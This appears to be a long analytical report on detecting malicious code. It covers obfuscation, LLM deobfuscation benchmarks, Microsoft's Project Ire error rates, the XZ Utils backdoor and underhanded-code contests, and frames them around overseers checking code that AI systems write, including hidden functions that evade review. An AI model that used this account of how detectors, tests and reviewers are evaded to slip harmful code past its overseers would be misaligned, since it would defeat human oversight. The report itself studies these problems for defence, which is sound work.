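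When none of the harmless files were packed, the best clue was usually a short byte pattern that a common compiler leaves in ordinary programs. When packed harmless files were included, the classifiers relied on fragments of digital signatures, which legitimate companies attach to their software more often than criminals do. A signature is reasonable evidence of where a file came from, but it doesn't show what the file does.

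None of the study's mixtures contained unpacked malware, so it cannot show how the classifiers would treat such files. The study also infers what a classifier relies on from a simpler model that imitates the classifier. On a second collection, this method attributed almost everything to a single feature, but the feature was different in each run. That casts some doubt on the explanations as well as the classifiers.

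Obfuscation also affects detectors that read source code, though how much depends heavily on what the detector examines. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested tools that look for malware in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Obfuscation cut one tool's recall from 78% to 47%. The paper's own method uses the order in which a program calls outside functions, which ordinary rewriting leaves unchanged, and was 98% accurate on the obfuscated packages.

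### Language models as readers

Language models can help defenders by making obfuscated code readable again. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, put an internet address in 336 harmless JavaScript programs and prepared 13 versions of each, one plain and 12 obfuscated. Analysts look for such addresses because they can reveal which server a malicious program contacts. Four of the five models found the address in the plain version and in all four versions obfuscated without encryption. All five almost always failed when encryption hid the address, even though the program contained the key.

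The failure is probably weak evidence about current systems. The models date mostly from 2024, and the prompt demanded a bare answer in a fixed format, so they could not work through the decryption before answering. An agent that can run code would also have other ways to find the address. But a model that fails to find an address may invent one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 4.8% of its answers, and most of the false addresses in the experiment were the same address. An analyst who blocked it could have cut off a legitimate machine.

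Compiled programs are harder to read because compilation discards most names and much of the original structure. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models on a benchmark of about 2.1 million obfuscated programs, generated from 2,092 originals. Models trained to reason step by step held up best, and on real malicious files they reduced the complexity of the code by nearly 60%. But under heavy obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 63% on a measure of how much of the original meaning its rewrite kept. For oversight, a tidy rewrite that has lost the harmful part is worse than an unreadable original. Analysts can use a model's rewrite to decide where to look, but they should check what they find against the program itself.

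Obfuscation makes code harder to check partly by making files longer, since a scanner may skip a file that exceeds its model's input limit. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a program that simplifies and shortens JavaScript packages before a model reads them. In tests on 512 large files, with three models and two types of scanner, the program raised the share of code analysed from 69–86% to 99–100%. The false-negative rate fell by up to 18.6 percentage points, and the analysis cost about a third less. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a benchmark with 4,515 obfuscated malicious programs, also found that language models were good at simplifying them.

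### Refusing code that is hard to read

An overseer that sets the format could avoid most of these problems by rejecting any code that is hard to read. For example, a company that commissions software from an AI system can demand source code, limit file length, ban blocks of encoded data and send back anything its reviewers cannot follow, since the AI can rewrite it with little effort. The company should then build the program from the reviewed source, because otherwise the program it runs may not match the one it read.

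Some of these rules concern only the program's text, so Rice's theorem does not prevent a checker from enforcing them. Readability as a whole still needs human judgement, because a program can measure a function's length but cannot reliably detect a misleading name.

The rule must also cover everything the program loads. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* examined 19 malicious packages that had escaped detection, and in eight cases the harmful code was in a separate package that the first one depended on. An overseer who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong with it.

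The policy is much less attractive for software from strangers. Microsoft's Project Ire, an AI system that analyses suspected malware, has to accept files in whatever form they arrive. Suppose 20 files in a collection of 1,000 are malicious and, as in the security company's figures, 75% of the malicious files and 50% of the harmless ones are packed. An analyst who refuses every packed file would refuse 15 malicious files and 490 harmless ones, so only 3% of the refusals would be correct, and five malicious files would still get through. If the shares were 58% and 54%, as in the 2014 downloads, the rule would do little better than refusing files at random.

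Unreadable code is not always deliberately obfuscated. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and many programs written in good faith are hard to follow because the programmers were in a hurry or wanted the code to run fast. An overseer who rejected all unreadable code would have to do without these programs or have them rewritten.

Readable code can also do harm. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found that only 40 of the 92 malicious PyPI packages it detected used any obfuscation. The true share of malicious packages that are obfuscated may be higher, since obfuscated ones are more likely to escape detection, but plainly written malware is still common.

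Attackers may not need to obfuscate their code. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The tools based on machine learning had become much less accurate over time. The paper attributes this to malware that looks increasingly like ordinary code, because obfuscation is unnecessary where nobody scans the packages. It traces the errors of all the tools to one ambiguity between what code can do and what its author intends.

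## Project Ire: how much malware an AI analyst missed

Project Ire, which Microsoft announced in August 2025, is an AI agent that examines a compiled program and decides whether it is malicious. It receives no information about the program's origin or purpose. Human analysts do this job by *reverse engineering*, or working out what a program does from its compiled file, which is slow and expensive. Microsoft tested Ire once on public files and once on files that its other automated tools could not classify. Ire caught most of the malware in the first test and about a quarter in the second.

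### How Ire reaches a verdict

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how Ire analyses a file. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas of interest, then others reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of which parts of the program can run after which. A language model works through the program function by function. It calls decompilers, which turn compiled code back into something like source code, and summarises what each important function does. Every finding goes into a "chain of evidence" that a security team can audit. Ire then writes a report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

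Ire can also call a validator, which compares the claims in its report with the chain of evidence. The validator uses statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one case, Ire correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software, but misidentified another function in the same file as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the team later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules.

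The validator can show that a claim lacks evidence, but it can't show that the verdict is right. According to Microsoft, malware classification "lacks a computable validator". Many features, such as protection against reverse engineering, appear in both harmless and malicious programs, and only expert review can determine what they indicate in a given file. Ire's verdict is therefore a human-interpreted output, even though it is about code.

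### The two tests

The first test used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly.

The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft had set aside for its expert reverse engineers because no other automated tool at the company could classify them. All were newer than the training data of Ire's language models.

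| | Public drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged files that are malicious) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall (share of malicious files caught) | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The share of malware that Ire missed rose from 17% to 74%, probably mainly because Microsoft's other tools had already dealt with the easier files. The driver test may also have overstated Ire's ability. Descriptions of those public drivers could have been in its language models' training data, and the malicious and benign drivers came from different sources, so they may have differed in ways unrelated to harm. The same kind of difference raises the scores of classifiers that learn to recognise packers instead of malware.

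Microsoft's later publications do not update the recall of 0.26 on the hard files. The project page, *Project Ire*, gives precision and recall only for the driver test. According to the page, Ire will become part of Defender, Microsoft's security software, under the name Binary Analyzer. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, a post from June 2026, describes one successful case and gives no new error rates. The 0.26 figure comes from an August 2025 prototype. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a current version would probably catch more.

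### What the second test implies

Microsoft does not state how many of the hard files were malicious, but the three published rates determine it. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of malicious files), *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for precision. Out of all the files, a share *rb* is malicious and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) is benign and flagged, so

*p* = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

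Solving for the base rate gives

*b* / (1 − *b*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*f* / *r*) = (0.89 / 0.11) × (0.04 / 0.26) ≈ 1.24,

so *b* is about 55%. For a round 4,000 files, that leads to the following counts, all of which are derived from Microsoft's rates rather than published by the company:

| Derived counts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
| Benign | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
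| Total | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Because Microsoft rounded its rates, the true share of malicious files could be between about 50% and 60%, and the number missed between about 1,500 and 1,800.

In this test, 89% of the files that Ire flagged were malicious, compared with 55% of the whole collection. A pass was only weak evidence that a file was safe, because about 49% of the files that Ire passed were also malicious.

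Ire's usefulness depends on what happens to the files it passes. If experts still examine them, Ire has found about 580 malicious files that the other tools could not classify, along with about 70 false alarms. If the company treats the passed files as safe, about 1,640 malicious files get through. An overseer who wants to know that a program contains nothing malicious would also be relying on Ire's passes, and a recall of 0.26 is close to useless for that purpose.

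### The same error rates where malware is rare

More than half of the hard files were malicious, which is far from typical of the files on an ordinary computer. Suppose that a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate examines 10,000 files, of which 1% are malicious. It catches 26 of the 100 malicious files and misses 74. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 benign files, or 396. The formula gives a precision of

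(0.26 × 0.01) / (0.26 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06.

About 94% of the flags are now false alarms, although the detector is no less accurate on either kind of file. For half of the flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.26%.

This is not a forecast for Ire, because it would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary files than on files chosen for their difficulty. The driver test's precision of 0.98 would not carry over to ordinary files either, because malware is less common among them than among the drivers, around half of which must have been malicious to produce the published rates.

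A detector's designer can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (G DATA, 2022), by the malware analyst Karsten Hahn, gives an example from his master's thesis. Hahn built a detector that looked for structural anomalies in Windows files and tested it on 49,814 clean and 103,275 malicious samples. At one setting, it caught 98.47% of the malware but flagged 8.81% of the clean files. When he pushed false alarms as low as he could, to 0.17%, it caught only 37.80% of the malware.

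The next table applies Hahn's rates and Ire's to the same imagined 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious. The counts and precision are derived.

| Detector and setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ire, rates from hard files | 26 | 74 | 396 | 6% |
| Ire, rates from drivers | 83 | 17 | 198 | 30% |
| Hahn's detector, high recall | 98 | 2 | 872 | 10% |
| Hahn's detector, few false alarms | 38 | 62 | 17 | 69% |

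Hahn's cautious setting misses 62 of the 100 malicious files, yet it may be the more practical of his two settings. A false alarm can make an antivirus product delete or block a file that the computer needs. G DATA estimates that the main Windows folder holds roughly 500,000 files, so a false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. Hahn concludes that an antivirus product's rate must stay below 0.001%, or one clean file in 100,000. Ire's false-positive rate on the hard files was 4,000 times that limit.

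That comparison is somewhat unfair to Ire, because a product can use it as one of several layers. Each layer catches some malware that the others miss, so low recall in any single layer does little damage. But a false alarm from one layer usually becomes a false alarm from the whole product. Ire is best suited to being the last layer, where the other tools have already cleared most harmless files and the base rate of malware is high.

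### Why antivirus products catch nearly everything in consumer tests

The best evidence that malware is easy to classify comes from laboratory tests of antivirus products. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) exposed 20 consumer products to 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. On average, the products protected the computer against 99.79% of them. The best two missed two files each, and the worst missed 91. Microsoft Defender missed seven and raised three false alarms.

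AV-TEST, another laboratory, reported similar results. In *The best security solutions for Windows 11*, Selinger (2026) found that eight of 14 home products caught all of the more than 12,000 samples in March and April, although the weakest products scored 91.7% and 96.2% in parts of the test. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) lists average industry detection rates for May and June of 100% for 11,772 widespread samples and 99.9% for 224 new attacks. The products also wrongly flagged an average of two files out of more than 1.2 million legitimate ones, or about one in 600,000, which is well within Hahn's limit.

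These excellent results make it hard to argue that malware detection fails in general. They differ so much from Ire's result on the hard files mainly because of how the testers chose the samples.

AV-Comparatives used field data to select recent, common malware. It stopped collecting samples in early February and tested the products, with their latest updates, in early March, so vendors had about a month to encounter each file and add it to their catalogues. AV-TEST's main collection consists of widespread malware from the previous four weeks. In *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (2026), a report on business products, Selinger writes that these samples had been circulating for days and that vendors should have known about them.

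Microsoft chose its hard files in almost the opposite way, by leaving out everything its automated tools could classify. If existing products stop 99.9% of a million malicious files, a new tool that is given only the remaining 1,000 and catches 26% of them has poor recall, but it still stops 260 files that would otherwise have got through. Both rates can be correct for the same day's malware.

The consumer tests also allow a product to do more than classify a file, whereas Ire had to reach a verdict from the file alone. AV-Comparatives first has each product scan the samples, and then runs any that the scans missed. A product can still earn credit if it blocks the malware as it runs or reverses the changes it makes. Defender's scans detected 89.2% of the samples without an internet connection and 98.1% with access to Microsoft's online services. Once the remaining samples had run, Defender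 had protected the computer against 99.93%. The last gain comes partly from blocking or reversing what a program does, which Cohen's theorem does not restrict.

The 20 scores are also not independent, because several products share detection engines. For example, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's.

Familiarity is a weaker explanation for AV-TEST's 99.9% result on new attacks, since vendors had less time to catalogue those files. But the sample is small, a new file may closely resemble older malware, and the products can use clues from the web page or email that delivered it. Someone at the laboratory must also have established that a file is malicious before it can enter the test. The consumer tests therefore mostly measure recognition of known malware and its close relatives. Vendors would have no record of a hidden function that an AI system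 wrote for one customer's software.

### Detectors age as malware changes

The laboratories test products with their latest updates. Without updates, a detector becomes less accurate as malware authors change their methods, a problem called *concept drift*. Testers can easily overlook it if they mix old and new files at random, because the detector then trains on some files that are newer than the ones in its test. TESSERACT, an influential earlier study, showed that such errors had inflated the results of Android malware detectors, as had unrealistic proportions of malicious and clean files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites TESSERACT as background to more recent work on Windows.

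*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than 3.2 million files that preserves chronological order. The training set covers 52 weeks from September 2023, and the test set covers the next 12 weeks. Even in that short period, 75 malware families absent from the training set each appeared at least ten times in the test set.

The loss of accuracy is often gradual. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided its test files into four groups by date, from June 2023 to December 2024, and measured detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A standard detector that uses file features such as headers and embedded text fell from 0.948 on the oldest group to 0.905 on the newest. The paper's own method, which looks for known code that does similar things, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. New malware often does the same things as old malware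 even when the files look different, so a detector that examines behaviour should lose accuracy more slowly. This is mildly encouraging for Ire, which also reasons about what functions do.

Over longer periods, the choice of method matters more. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later. Detectors that used features chosen by experts held up well. Most of the deep neural networks, many of which learn directly from a file's bytes, "only excel right after deployment".

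Regular retraining helps, but not equally for every kind of malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes classifiers that each separate one malware family from benign files. The researchers retrained them periodically, using two-month windows of data. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but dropped to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, wacatac. The researchers also tried to predict such drops by measuring how much a classifier's rules had changed, but these measures had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the next change in accuracy, too weak for a company to rely on as a warning.

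### Misses count only after someone finds them

A false alarm is usually discovered quickly, because a user complains that a legitimate program has stopped working. When a detector misses malware, nobody complains until someone discovers the harm or examines the file again. Until then, the detector's records show the same result as for a file it correctly passed.

Suppose a detector has caught 90 malicious files and investigators have since found ten that it missed. Its measured recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. If another 20 malicious files remain undiscovered, its true recall is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Nobody can calculate the true recall at the time, because it depends on files that everyone believes are clean.

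The case in Microsoft's June 2026 post shows how long a miss can remain hidden. The file was a variant of LOTUSLITE, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Researchers at the security company Acronis had already described another version. On 28 May, only one of 72 security products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the variant. A week later, seven of 70 did, and products from several large vendors still missed it. Hahn cautions that the versions on VirusTotal have only a fraction of the abilities of the full products, which may have protected some customers better.

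Ire identified the variant as malicious in a single run, without access to Acronis's report. One function's name suggested that it worked with a network driver, but Ire did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic, because the code did not show it. Microsoft warns that such suggestive text in a file can bias a language model's verdict. The case is good evidence that Ire can recognise behaviour in a file that most products passed. But it provides no information about recall, because Microsoft's researchers had searched for files that matched Acronis's description and already had reason to think this one was malicious.

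Undiscovered malware also affects the datasets that researchers use to test detectors. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and benign if none does when VirusTotal scans it again at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discard files in between. The delay catches many early misses, but they still label a malicious file benign if every product misses it on the second scan. If a new detector correctly flags that file, researchers will count the result as a false positive. Discarding the disputed files also removes some of the files a detector is most likely to get wrong.

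The delay allowed Joyce and colleagues to assemble a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products had flagged at first. The standard detector released with the collection caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set, at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector's performance fell substantially on the challenge set. The challenge set contains only malware that the industry eventually noticed. Any malware it never noticed may be among the files labeled benign.

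The figures for Ire's hard files probably have a similar weakness. Microsoft does not explain how it determined which files were malicious, but it had intended them for expert review, so its analysts presumably decided. If the analysts and Ire both judged a malicious file safe, Ire's answer was scored as correct, and the count of 1,640 missed files would be too low.

The undercount is probably worst for malware written for a single target, because far fewer people have a chance to notice it. Widespread malware reaches thousands of computers, and one suspicious user or analyst is enough to expose it.

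## The XZ Utils backdoor: malicious code in a public project

Malware can reach many computers unnoticed inside software that people already trust. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a free compression package included in most Linux distributions, contained a *backdoor*, a hidden function that lets an attacker in without a normal login. Anyone could read the project's source code, its maintainers signed each release, and automated tests ran on the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, found the backdoor because he noticed that another program on his machine was using too much processor time.

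### How the attacker became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code changes. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. Lasse Collin, who had led the design of the file format and maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, accepted several. From April 2022, other correspondents complained that the project was moving too slowly and needed a new maintainer. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the correspondents were probably fakes meant to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published their first release in March 2023.

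The attack began almost a year later, on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added the malicious files. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day and version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor, on 9 March. The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Someone with a particular secret key could send hidden commands at the start of a connection and run anything on the server. OpenSSH does not use the compression library directly, but several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with a system component that loads the library. A person reviewing either project alone would have had little reason to think about the other.

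### An unexplained half-second

Freund became suspicious while running small benchmarks, for which he wanted the machine to be quiet. OpenSSH was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. He explained this in a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), correcting the popular story that one of his own logins had been slow. In his public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a failed login took about 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the malicious one. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then found that the original project's releases were the source. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, dates his first message to Debian's security team to 27 March. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

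Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory mistakes. Cox records that other people had been getting such errors since 4 March, more than three weeks earlier, at the exact point where the backdoor's code began. On 8 March, Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The next day Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the malicious files, and said they had regenerated the files to make them easier to reproduce.

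An automatic check had therefore pointed to the right place, but someone still had to decide what the errors meant. The explanation they were given was a human-interpreted output, and it came from the maintainer, who was the attacker. Version 5.6.0 also contained what seems to have been an ordinary bug, which caused crashes on Gentoo, another distribution. This probably helped the attacker, because a new release with several faults does not look like an attack.

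### How close it came to wide release

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and to its "testing" branch on 5 March. Debian's advisory *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024) reported that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. Red Hat found the backdoor in nightly builds of the Fedora 40 beta, but not in stable Fedora or in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, its main commercial product.

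Jia Tan was trying to get the backdoor into more Linux distributions. They emailed a Fedora developer about the update in late February, and on 28 March they asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. Ubuntu 24.04 was due that April. After Freund's report, its publisher delayed the beta by a week to rebuild every package. Without that report, the backdoor could plausibly have reached ordinary servers within weeks.

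The backdoor might not have worked there for long. On 5 March, developers of the component that connected OpenSSH to the compression library merged a change that removed the connection. They were reducing the component's dependencies and apparently knew nothing about the attack. Cox judges that the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted the new version.

### What reviewers could have seen

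Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test whether it handles them safely. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation explained that many of these files were made by hand, so there was no better source for them than the files themselves. A reviewer could see that new files had been added but could not learn much by reading them. The reviewer could have asked for the program that generated them, and had good reason to, because Jia Tan claimed to have regenerated them.

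According to Collin's statement *xz backdoor*, which he posted as Larhzu, the instructions that activated this code were never in the repository. Jia Tan put them only in the release archives, the packaged downloads from which many distributions build their software. Someone who read every line in the repository would therefore have missed the step that made the test files dangerous. Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself.

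The signatures did not help, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Each signature correctly identified who had made the archive.

A program could have done part of the missing check by generating a fresh archive from the repository, comparing it with the published one, and reporting any difference that the normal packaging steps don't explain. Arch Linux made the comparison unnecessary on 28 March by building the package from the repository instead, and another operating system, Haiku, made a similar change two days later. If distributions had already done this, the attacker would have had to put the trigger where reviewers could read it. The attack would have been harder to hide, though reviewers might still have missed it.

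One harmful change was visible in ordinary source code. In late February, Jia Tan introduced a tiny typo that caused the build process to always treat a protective feature called Landlock as unavailable. Cox notes that the record lists Collin as the committer, and thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo. The change did not contribute to the OpenSSH backdoor, and its purpose is unclear. Reading the source could have revealed the problem, but even an experienced maintainer could read the relevant lines without noticing it.

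Ordinary tests had little chance of exposing the backdoor. They checked compression, which still worked, and no tester had the secret key. The malicious code also stayed inactive in some debugging environments. Jia Tan also had some control over the testing. In 2023, they arranged to receive bug reports from Google's automated testing service for open-source software, and later made those tests run without a feature that the backdoor would rely on. Cox acknowledges that the second change may have been innocent. Either way, passing tests is weak evidence that code is safe when its author can decide what the tests cover and who sees the results.

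### What one discovery says about detection rates

Cox describes the attack as apparently the first serious *known* supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, meaning an attack that reaches users through software they depend on. Nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered, so the case cannot show what share of such attacks are discovered. The expected number of discoveries would be one if there had been a single attack and detection were certain, or if there had been ten attacks, each with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. The case also does not show how many cruder attempts maintainers have quietly rejected.

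The XZ Utils backdoor shows that public source code, valid signatures and automated tests, even together, do not guarantee that a release is free of malicious code.

The case also offers good evidence for the optimistic side. Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, yet he traced a small delay to a sophisticated backdoor. He could do so partly because the project was public, which let him compare the archives with the repository and follow the history of the suspicious files. Others helped as soon as he told them. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Red Hat reports that 48 organisations took part in the coordinated response. The project's openness made the attack much faster to confirm, although public review had not prevented it.

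The attacker also spent more than two years on a backdoor that reached no known stable release. The delay that exposed the backdoor came from work it had to do before it could take control. Hidden functions often have side effects because they make a program do something extra. But Freund noticed the delay by chance, while running a benchmark for unrelated work, and a security policy cannot depend on chance discoveries.

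Analysts could easily recognize the malicious code once they had a copy. When Red Hat looked up the malicious component's digital fingerprint on VirusTotal, it found no record of that exact file, though some antivirus products might still have detected it. Antivirus software later flagged the test files left in the project's history, although Collin considers them harmless without the trigger. Removing them would have meant deleting eight changes from the record, and the project left them in place.

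Even a well-known backdoor can stay in circulation. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reported in 2025 that researchers at the security company Binarly had found 12 official Debian images that still contained the backdoor more than 15 months after its discovery. The images were on Docker Hub, a public repository of ready-made software environments. Debian's developers declined to remove them, saying they were old development builds, kept for historical purposes, that nobody should use on real systems. The backdoor had been detected, but the images remained because the developers judged the risk acceptable.

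### Innocent-looking code written for a contest

The strongest reason to think reviewers would catch malicious source code comes from programmers who have tried to deceive them. Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year, entrants had to hide a particular kind of harm, such as miscounting votes, in a clearly written C program.

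The last contest used a problem from nuclear disarmament. Entrants had to write a function that compares radiation measurements from a warhead with a reference sample, but wrongly reports a match under conditions a cheating country could arrange. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 submissions, about a third of which used the same quirk of computer arithmetic. The judges kept most of these off their shortlist because the code looked careless, the trigger was contrived, or the cheating country would have needed to tamper with the input. They praised another entry for its ingenuity but thought it was complicated enough to arouse suspicion. Evidently, it is hard to write code that looks innocent and also fails in a useful way.

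In a forum discussion about whether evaluating AI work is easier than producing it, one commenter took the contest as encouraging evidence, recalling that decent software engineers could fairly easily catch almost all the entries with tests, basic compiler warnings and an editor with syntax highlighting. Another participant had looked at the 2008 winners, could not tell what was going on, and wanted to see an experiment. The first commenter replied that a simple test would expose one of them, but conceded that this made the comparison with AI less exact. The commenter's more careful claim was that it is hard to plant a bug that causes a *specific* outcome and survives thorough auditing and testing.

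Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, tried something close to that experiment. Wheeler worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, and used 40 programs from the Obfuscated V Contest, a 2004 competition to miscount votes that inspired Underhanded C. He selected five simple countermeasures:

- a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs;
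- strict limits on macros, which replace one piece of code with another before compilation;
- a ban on names that use letters easily confused with digits;
- colouring and reformatting that expose code hidden among comments;
- a large set of compiler warnings.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Caught by at least one countermeasure | 30 |
| Missed because of an apparent compiler bug | 1 |
| Missed, but suspicious to a reader in Wheeler's judgement | 6 |
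| Missed and not suspicious | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

This supports much of the commenter's claim. Simple tools caught 75% of programs written to fool people, and Wheeler thought further warnings could catch the last three. The same kind of trick appeared outside contests in 2003, when someone tried to add malicious code to the Linux kernel by writing one equals sign where a reader would expect two. A standard compiler warning can detect this.

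But 75% is probably too high an estimate for new attacks, because Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the programs. He also predicted what the memory-error tool would find instead of running it on each program. He didn't test the countermeasures on honest code, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters because the warnings also flag innocent mistakes. Wheeler cites research in which an established set of rules for C produced far too many false alarms.

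His experience also suggests that a flaw can be hard to confirm even after somebody has pointed it out. The contest had published a short explanation of each program's trick. Wheeler found four of the explanations wrong, misleading or impossible to match to the published code. One of these programs contained no attack, so he excluded that program from the 40. An accusation helps a reviewer only if it is accurate and specific. But he found the tricks easier to spot with practice, and suggested training reviewers on examples.

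### Contest programs and large projects

A contest program is a poor model for the XZ attack. It is usually short and does one job, and every reader knows its author is cheating. The contest also rewards code that survives close reading, whereas the XZ attacker put the important parts where few people would read them. None of Wheeler's countermeasures for source code would have examined compressed test data or detected that a release archive differed from its repository. His study also reasonably leaves out deliberately unreadable code, since reviewers can reject it on sight, but the maintainers of a compression library had a legitimate reason to accept files that nobody could read.

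In a large project, a fault can also depend on several parts that each look harmless alone. The harmful behaviour of the winning entry in 2015 came from just two files, which treated the same kind of number differently. The XZ attack depended on test files, a release archive and another organisation's changes to OpenSSH.

In other respects the contest is easier than a real attack. An entrant has to satisfy a few judges once, while real malicious code has to keep working for months on different machines and with different tools. The XZ backdoor ran into trouble within days, when Valgrind began to report errors. So the commenter was probably right that precise, lasting sabotage is difficult, and a company that commissions software can make it harder still by running Wheeler's checks.

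## When permission decides whether code is malicious

The XZ backdoor would have let a stranger run commands on other people's servers. OpenSSH, the program it targeted, lets administrators do the same on their own servers, and the difference is whether the owner agreed. Similarly, a backup tool that encrypts files to protect them from thieves may use the same standard encryption functions as ransomware, which locks owners out of their own files.

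Code often contains clues to whether it is malicious. A program that displays a ransom demand or hides from the user is very probably an attack, but other programs give an analyst much less evidence. According to the Northern District of California's June 2024 *Order Denying Defendant’s Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, the privacy product RegHunter 2 has a function that deletes files so that nobody can recover them. The owner of a computer may want that before selling it, but an intruder could use it to destroy a company's records. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to know who started the deletion and whether they had the right to.

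Evans's program that replaces advertisements raised the same question of permission. Answering it can be difficult even for a court or a research team.

### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

RegHunter's maker, Enigma Software, competes with Malwarebytes in selling security software. From 2008 to 2016, Malwarebytes's products did not flag or quarantine Enigma's. On 5 October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its software began to quarantine RegHunter 2 and SpyHunter 4, Enigma's main anti-malware program. It labelled them "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued two days later.

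Malwarebytes said Enigma's products were *scareware*, software that reports harmless files and browser cookies with alarming graphics to convince users that something is wrong. Enigma said Malwarebytes was retaliating because Enigma had sued a Malwarebytes affiliate. An analyst could run Enigma's SpyHunter to see which files it reported and how, but that would not show whether Enigma meant to frighten people or Malwarebytes meant to hurt a rival.

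The new criteria included some that a tester could measure fairly well, such as how hard a program is to uninstall, and others that depend on taste, such as whether it "diminishes user experience". Malwarebytes told its users that it also used its judgement to list some programs that did not neatly fit the criteria.

In December 2016, Enigma offered its customers a "Countermeasure", an installer that disabled Malwarebytes's products so that SpyHunter could run. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites as "malicious". Microsoft's Project Ire identified a malicious program that also shut down antivirus software. Enigma's installer did much the same thing, but openly and for customers who had chosen to download it.

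### Can a court prove that software is not malicious?

The Lanham Act, the US law that Enigma relied on, lets a company sue over false advertising only if the advertisement makes a false statement of fact, not opinion. The trial court dismissed the case in 2017 under a different law, which protects companies that filter objectionable material. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in 2019, holding that this protection did not cover blocking driven by hostility to a competitor. In 2021 the trial court dismissed the case again, this time because it considered the labels opinions.

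In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), two of three appeal judges disagreed about two of the labels:

| Label | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | Fact | Opinion |
| "Threat" | Fact | Opinion |
| "Potentially unwanted program" | Too vague to be a factual claim | Opinion |

The majority treated a statement as factual if it is specific, measurable and can be proved false. It stressed that when a security company tells a customer that a program is a "threat", a reasonable person would take that to mean malware. One dictionary it cited defines malware as software written with the intent to disrupt or damage, and another as software used to get into someone's computer "without authorization" to impair it. The majority concluded that whether a program fits such a definition is a yes-or-no question that evidence can answer.

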